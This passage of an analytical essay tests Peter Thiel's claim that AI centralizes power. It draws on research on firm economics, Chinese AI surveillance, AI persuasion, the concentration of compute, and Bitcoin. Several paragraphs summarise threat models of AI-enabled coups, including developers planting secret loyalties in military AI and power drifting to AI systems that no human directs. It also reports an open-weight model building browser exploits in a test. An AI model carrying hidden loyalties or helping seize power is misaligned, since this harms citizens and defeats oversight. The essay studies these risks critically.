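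Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, for example of two cafés in a chain. Each manager can put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning the neighborhood's tastes. She will put in more if she can bargain for a larger share of the result. The outcome depends on two numbers. The first, λ, is the factor by which the output of her effort rises when headquarters coordinates both cafés. The second, α, is the share of her contribution, from 0 to 1, that she could still realize if she left headquarters and carried on alone.

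The part of her incentive that depends on ownership is λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers, where α/2 reflects her ability to walk away. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters' own incentive is also stronger when it owns the cafés, so above this threshold central ownership produces more in total. If α is 0.2, coordination has to make her effort more than 1.6 times as productive to pass the threshold.

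All of this assumes that her knowledge can be transferred to headquarters. If it can't, headquarters gains nothing by owning a café it doesn't know how to run, and local ownership always produces more. That is Hayek's conclusion, and AI overturns it by making the knowledge transferable.

Processing power matters even more in a large chain. With *N* cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of *K*, the threshold becomes

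λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

If headquarters can follow only ten of 100 cafés and α stays at 0.2, λ has to exceed about 12, which is hardly plausible. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, λ only has to exceed 1.2.

Some companies centralized this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples.

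The economist Avi Goldfarb doubts that knowledge will flow only toward the center. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he points out that a franchise's headquarters also has hard-won knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains. AI could give that knowledge to the person running the café, who might then no longer need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen but expect the benefits of coordination to outweigh it where businesses depend heavily on one another. Theory alone can't settle which effect is stronger, because that depends on whose knowledge AI makes easier to copy and who can afford the AI.

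Goldfarb also says he has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about socialism from a model of firms. These objections are more serious than quibbles. A café chain that plans everything internally still buys flour at a market price, aims at profit and loses customers if it plans badly. A planned economy has none of these guides. So although the model gives good reason to think AI will produce larger companies, it gives little reason to think AI will let a state replace them.

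Even within the model, a manager who owns nothing has less reason to learn about her neighborhood, so headquarters may end up with an accurate copy of outdated knowledge. Its rivals will also be using AI, which gives everyone more changes to keep up with.

Thiel's longer version of the slogan, that AI is "centralizing", is therefore easier to defend than "communist". A company that moves decisions to its headquarters is centralizing, but it still depends on the market around it.

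### Why rulers need other people

The case for the political claim is stronger, because a dictator who leaves markets alone, as in the hybrid Thiel described in 2020, avoids most of these problems.

Rulers need other people to arrest crowds, collect taxes and run power stations. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can stall or leak, and workers can strike. When Soviet hard-liners tried to seize power in August 1991, they gave up within three days, partly because the forces they relied on would not storm the Russian parliament. Even a brutal government has to keep many people obedient through pay, persuasion or fear, and any of them may change sides. If AI systems could do these people's jobs, the government would need far fewer of them.

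In their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways someone might exploit this. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later buys. A small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan a takeover. A company executive who has never held office could take either of the last two routes.

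A coup of this kind needs machines that can do most of what soldiers do, including physical work, much of which armies still rely on people to do. The plotter also has to trust the machines. Methods for checking how an AI system will behave in a new situation are imperfect, and a dictator who had dismissed his human soldiers would have nobody to call on if the system stopped obeying him. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but everyone else would lose power whether or not the system obeyed him.

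*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it. Governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work, according to the paper. For more than a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to labor. If AI does the work instead, a state can live on taxes from AI profits and has little reason to represent its citizens. Citizens could still vote, but companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of that profit on influencing laws.

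Oil states offer a rough comparison. Several Gulf monarchies depend on oil and gas revenue and give their citizens little say in government, which fits the argument. But Norway also has a lot of oil and is a democracy. It had elections, courts and a free press long before it found oil, so the institutions a country has when the money arrives may matter as much as where the money comes from.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects more broadly in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios show a society sliding toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He argues that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People also respond to what they expect, as when depositors rush to withdraw money from a bank they believe is failing. He therefore expects serious conflict over AI before it has taken most people's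 jobs.

This criticism is fair, especially since people who resist early can still withhold their labor. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and answer that economic, cultural and political pressures would reinforce one another. That explains why resistance could fail, but not why there would be so little of it. Still, resistance might not lead to freedom. Governments often take on emergency powers during unrest, and a government that already had AI surveillance could use them more easily.

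Gradual disempowerment also differs from what Thiel feared in 2018, because no party or dictator would necessarily gain the control that ordinary people lose. Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power may pass to AI systems that no human effectively directs.

### Would AI mislead a dictator?

Later in 2018, the historian Yuval Noah Harari made an argument much like Thiel's in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*. He wrote that dictatorships fell behind in the twentieth century because nobody could process all of a country's information in one place. In his view, AI could make centralizing information an advantage, since it generally works better with more data. For example, a government that forced all its citizens to hand over their DNA and medical records would gain a large lead in medical research.

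The medical example is weaker than it looks, because democracies can pool data too. Half a million volunteers have given samples and health records to the UK Biobank. Harari's general point about surveillance is harder to answer, because few people would volunteer to be watched.

In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace reply to this line of thought by arguing that AI can feed a dictator's own mistakes back to him. If police mostly search one district, they will mostly find crime there, and a system trained on their records will send them back. Journalists, courts and opposition parties have some chance of exposing the error in a democracy, but in a dictatorship people are afraid to point it out, and the ruler may trust the system more than his advisers because a computer has no reason to flatter him. The three also think AI can harm democracies by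 deepening their political divisions.

This is Shalizi's point about lying to planners, applied to politics. During China's Great Leap Forward in the late 1950s, for example, officials reported huge harvests that did not exist, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved.

But Thiel's potato example is a good answer to that case, because a government with satellite images and a decent model can estimate a harvest without asking any official. AI is therefore likely to help dictators most with things they can measure directly, such as crops, traffic and the location of a phone, and least with learning what people think, because people who know they are being watched will hide their opinions.

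More importantly, the objection shows only that a dictator with AI may govern badly, not that he would lose power. A police force that arrests a thousand people to catch ten real opponents has made 990 mistakes, but a ruler who answers to no court may still consider that a success.

### One ruler or an elected government?

An elected government can use the same AI tools, so AI favors dictators only if they gain more from those tools than elected governments do. They don't in economic planning, because a dictator knows no better than an elected government how many towels to make, and he gets less honest information about whether people are happy with the result.

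For controlling people, machines are probably more useful to a dictator than to an elected government. An elected government that most people accept as legitimate already has soldiers who follow lawful orders and citizens who mostly pay their taxes. Machines might do some of this work more cheaply, but the government doesn't need them to survive. A dictator is always at risk of losing power if soldiers and citizens stop obeying, and so is an elected president who has lost an election and wants to stay in office.

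Democracies therefore have to worry about their own leaders as well as foreign dictators. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the political effects of centralization will depend mainly on how those in power are held accountable. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar similarly recommend that AI systems in government follow the law rather than the wishes of whoever is in charge. Such a rule would serve the same purpose as a soldier's oath to the constitution. It would also need outside inspectors to check that nobody had secretly changed the system, and a leader who wanted personal control would have a strong motive to keep them out.

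## Observation: where AI has concentrated power and where it has spread it

China offers the best evidence on whether AI helps rulers control people, because its local police forces publish much of what they buy. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared those purchases with records of local unrest.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The four economists collected nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 in which public security agencies bought from makers of facial-recognition AI. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. The economists also counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 in a database of news reports. They matched purchases to unrest by quarter and prefecture, a unit of local government below the province.

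When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a figure varies, police purchases of AI rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This doesn't prove that unrest caused the purchases, since a fast-growing city might have more of both. To isolate the effect of unrest, the economists used the weather, which affects whether crowds gather but gives the police little other reason to buy software. An algorithm chose the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted local unrest at times when there was unrest elsewhere in China. This method gave a larger effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

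It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy AI where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make AI look like a cause of unrest. The economists instead studied weather that usually brings people out to protest. Its effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller for each additional standard deviation of AI the police already owned. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run cities having both more technology and less unrest.

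Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is modest evidence that AI lets rulers depend on fewer people.

The main result is less firm than the paper's title suggests. Across the four versions of the test, chance alone would produce an effect this large between about one time in thirty and one time in twenty, and one in twenty is the usual cutoff for statistical significance. The effect was larger where police had also bought cameras, but in quarters with average weather those places had somewhat more unrest than others. The main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provinces, which make up almost 40% of police AI contracts in Xinjiang, where China has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

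Still, this is close to a fair test of Thiel's idea of valence, because all the prefectures share one political system but differ in how much AI they have. More AI seems to have strengthened the police against the public. But the buyers were local, so we can't tell from the study whether power also moved from the prefectures to Beijing.

It can't show whether AI favors dictatorships over democracies either. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), whose sources the economists used to trace exports, found AI surveillance in 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. This means that buying the technology is a poor sign of what a government will do with it. It doesn't mean that democracies are keener on surveillance, since rich countries can afford more of everything.

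### What repression does to the data

Governments can easily collect data on people's faces, which are visible in public, but opinions are harder to collect. The political scientist Eddie Yang describes a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). People who fear punishment censor themselves, so the more a government represses them, the less its AI can learn from what they write.

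Yang tested this on censorship, as Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a real political-sensitivity model from a Chinese company. Training on more censored posts barely improved the AI's accuracy, but training on posts from Chinese speakers on Twitter, who could write more freely, improved it significantly. Yang's later conference paper, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, adds that repression damages accuracy most during political crises, when a censor most needs it.

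The Twitter result also suggests that censors could use foreign posts to make up for what their own citizens won't write. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that authoritarian governments could collect these from X or Facebook. Large language models are already trained on text from around the world, so the shortage of domestic posts may matter less now than when Yang began. But foreign posts can't fully replace domestic ones, because Chinese users keep inventing new puns and euphemisms to get past the filters.

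Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in another paper called *AI-tocracy*, found a notable gap between the decisions of automated and human censors in China. They concluded that the automated system's main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. This centralizes power in the government even if the system often deletes the wrong posts.

Profiling is also difficult because serious opponents are rare. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) imagine a country where one citizen in 10,000 is a real threat and a system that is 99% accurate. Among a million people, it would flag 99 of the 100 threats and about 10,000 innocent people. A stricter cutoff would flag fewer innocent people but miss more threats. They conclude that a perfect police state is mathematically impossible.

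They are right about a perfect one. But cutting a million suspects to 10,000 makes the search about a hundred times easier, if the police have enough officers to check the list. They also accept that AI works well when the state already has a suspect and wants to confirm who or where he is. This helps reconcile Yang's results with those of Beraja and his colleagues, because recognizing a known face is much easier than guessing which stranger will turn against the government.

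Two of their cases show what happens when control fails. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the Covid health codes of bank depositors red to stop them from traveling to a protest. The codes were closer to a database than to AI, but they gave officials direct control over who could travel. Anger at such controls grew, and by the end of the year nationwide protests had helped end them. Iran installed AI cameras to catch women without a hijab, yet in January 2026 millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. To survive, the government still needed armed men who were willing to shoot at the protesters, and it may have killed more than 30,000 people.

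### Does AI know people better than they know themselves?

Thiel claimed at COSM that it does, and some evidence supports this. In 2015, Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell found that a program using people's Facebook likes could predict their answers to a personality questionnaire more accurately than their friends could. For some life outcomes, the program's predictions were also more accurate than those based on people's own answers.

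But being able to predict people doesn't mean AI can steer them. If personal knowledge gave AI great power over people's opinions, a message tailored to one person should persuade her much better than a generic one. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailoring the message nor letting people discuss the issue with the AI made it much more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), however, reports a large effect from discussion. In its British experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a written message from it, and over a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

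Newer models are more persuasive still. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers. According to Tadepalli (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026), AI moved people's views about 5 points more than the experts did over nearly 20,000 conversations. AI won mainly by supplying more information faster, which doesn't require deep knowledge of the listener. In the experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI changed what people did as well as what they thought.

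In those studies, however, the researchers chose the topic and participants had to engage with it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. Some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by 1 percentage point. Other participants used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make people listen to an argument.

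A state can force people to sit through a chatbot conversation, at school or in the army. It can also make every chatbot take the same line and block whatever contradicts it, whereas the experiment's participants could read anything they liked. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one company would struggle to change public opinion in a free country by slipping politics into its chatbot, but weak evidence about a dictatorship, and it covers only one policy. Even in a democracy, a shift of one percentage point could decide a close election if the chatbot reached enough voters.

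Tadepalli found no evidence of large-scale AI persuasion outside experiments. This is reassuring, though covert persuasion would be hard to spot. But a ruler doesn't need to persuade anyone if he can use AI to find and arrest protest organizers.

### Who owns the computers

The research organization Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Computing power is just as concentrated geographically. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

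The five companies compete hard with one another rather than acting as one authority, and they rent out much of the computing power they own. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half. But OpenAI and Anthropic relied almost entirely on the big owners for their computers, so a government that wanted to stop either of them could start with those few companies, most of whose machines are in one country.

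Competing with the leading AI developers has also become much more expensive. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Developers rarely publish such figures now, but their total spending gives a rough indication. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. That includes serving customers as well as training models, but it suggests that a newcomer would need billions of dollars a year to keep up.

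Following the leaders costs far less. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed models since January, a slightly longer lag than in October 2025. So anyone with suitable hardware can run a model close to the best that paid services offered a few months ago.

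Open-weight models spread power, including power that most people would rather not spread. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, a price that a criminal group could afford as easily as a dissident could.

The four-month lag also understates how far ahead the leaders are, because it compares only models that the public can use. The leading companies keep stronger models to themselves and can use them to build the next generation. Anyone with a copy of a model also needs computers to run it at scale. A user with one rented server might run a handful of AI agents, while the owner of a large data center can run hundreds of thousands of agents on the same model at once. If AI can do the work of officials, soldiers or researchers, the number of agents someone can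 run matters more than a few months' lead in model quality.

AI spreads and concentrates power at the same time. Ordinary people and small firms can do far more than they could in 2018, when Thiel first used his slogan, but the owners of the computers that run AI have gained even more. Thiel was right that power would concentrate at the top of the industry, though American companies hold it rather than a communist party.

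### China's open models

The best open-weight models are Chinese, which doesn't fit Thiel's picture of China as the home of centralized AI. American firms use them widely because they are cheap and easy to adapt. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model. Some members of Congress see Chinese AI as a security risk, and in 2025 they introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar federal agencies from most uses of it.

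An American company that has downloaded a Chinese model controls its own copy and can retrain it. In February 2025, the American firm Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. Chinese developers still have some influence over American firms, though this is much weaker than control, because the copies may still carry political bias or hidden flaws and the firms will depend on those developers for the next version.

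The party controls AI much more tightly at home. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how, since March 2022, large platforms have had to register algorithms that could affect public opinion, and a major update can trigger a security review. Later rules for generative AI added identity checks and human review of politically sensitive functions. Rory Truex, who studies Chinese politics, notes that some people expect chatbots to undermine dictatorships because chatbots are hard to censor. That is more plausible for a model running on someone's own computer than for a registered service that verifies users' identities.

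Chinese companies also have commercial reasons for openness. They have less computing power than their American rivals, and giving models away wins them users they couldn't serve from their own machines. The same technology is thus fairly open abroad but closely supervised in China. Law and business strategy explain that contrast better than the technology itself does.

### Is crypto any more libertarian?

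Thiel's claim that the Chinese Communist Party hates crypto holds up well. China closed its cryptocurrency exchanges in 2017, drove out Bitcoin miners in the spring of 2021 and declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal that September. Meanwhile its central bank developed a state-run digital yuan, so the party evidently objected to digital money only when it couldn't control it.

The ban also showed how hard Bitcoin is to shut down, since the network kept running throughout. Miners are the computer operators who compete to add new entries to the payment record and earn coins for it. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that China's share of mining fell from about two-thirds in 2020 to zero in July 2021, then recovered to about a fifth by early 2022 as miners resumed work in secret.

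Yet Bitcoin's ownership and mining are very concentrated. *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar, 2021) traced who held and mined bitcoins at the end of 2020. About 10,000 individual investors held 5 million bitcoins, more than a quarter of the total. The top 10% of miners had 90% of mining capacity, and about 50 miners had close to half. Large institutions have since become major holders too. By late 2025 the company Strategy held more than 600,000 bitcoins, and a fund run by the asset manager BlackRock held more than 700,000 for its investors.

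Most miners now work through pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards. In 2025 the two largest, Foundry and AntPool, added roughly half of all new entries. Anyone who controlled more than half of mining capacity could block payments or reverse recent ones, although miners can leave a pool quickly if its operator tries this.

Large miners have not gained control over Bitcoin's rules. In 2017, companies with more than 80% of mining capacity backed a plan to double the size of the blocks in which Bitcoin records payments. Many users refused to run the new software, and the companies dropped the plan. No customer of Amazon or Google has that kind of veto over how those companies develop AI, so Thiel's contrast between the two technologies is accurate in this respect.

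Governments have found ways to live with crypto and to use it. In March 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a national Bitcoin reserve from coins the government had seized. That October the Justice Department said it had taken custody of about 127,000 more bitcoins in a fraud case, which shows that a state can take coins if it obtains the keys. In July 2025 the United States passed a law requiring companies that issue stablecoins, which are tokens backed with dollars, to be able to freeze them when they receive a lawful order. A government can pressure a stablecoin's issuer, much like the issuer of the gold-backed currency that Thiel described at COSM. Someone who holds bitcoins with her own private key is still hard to control, but a person who buys them through an exchange or a BlackRock fund relies on a company that must obey the state.
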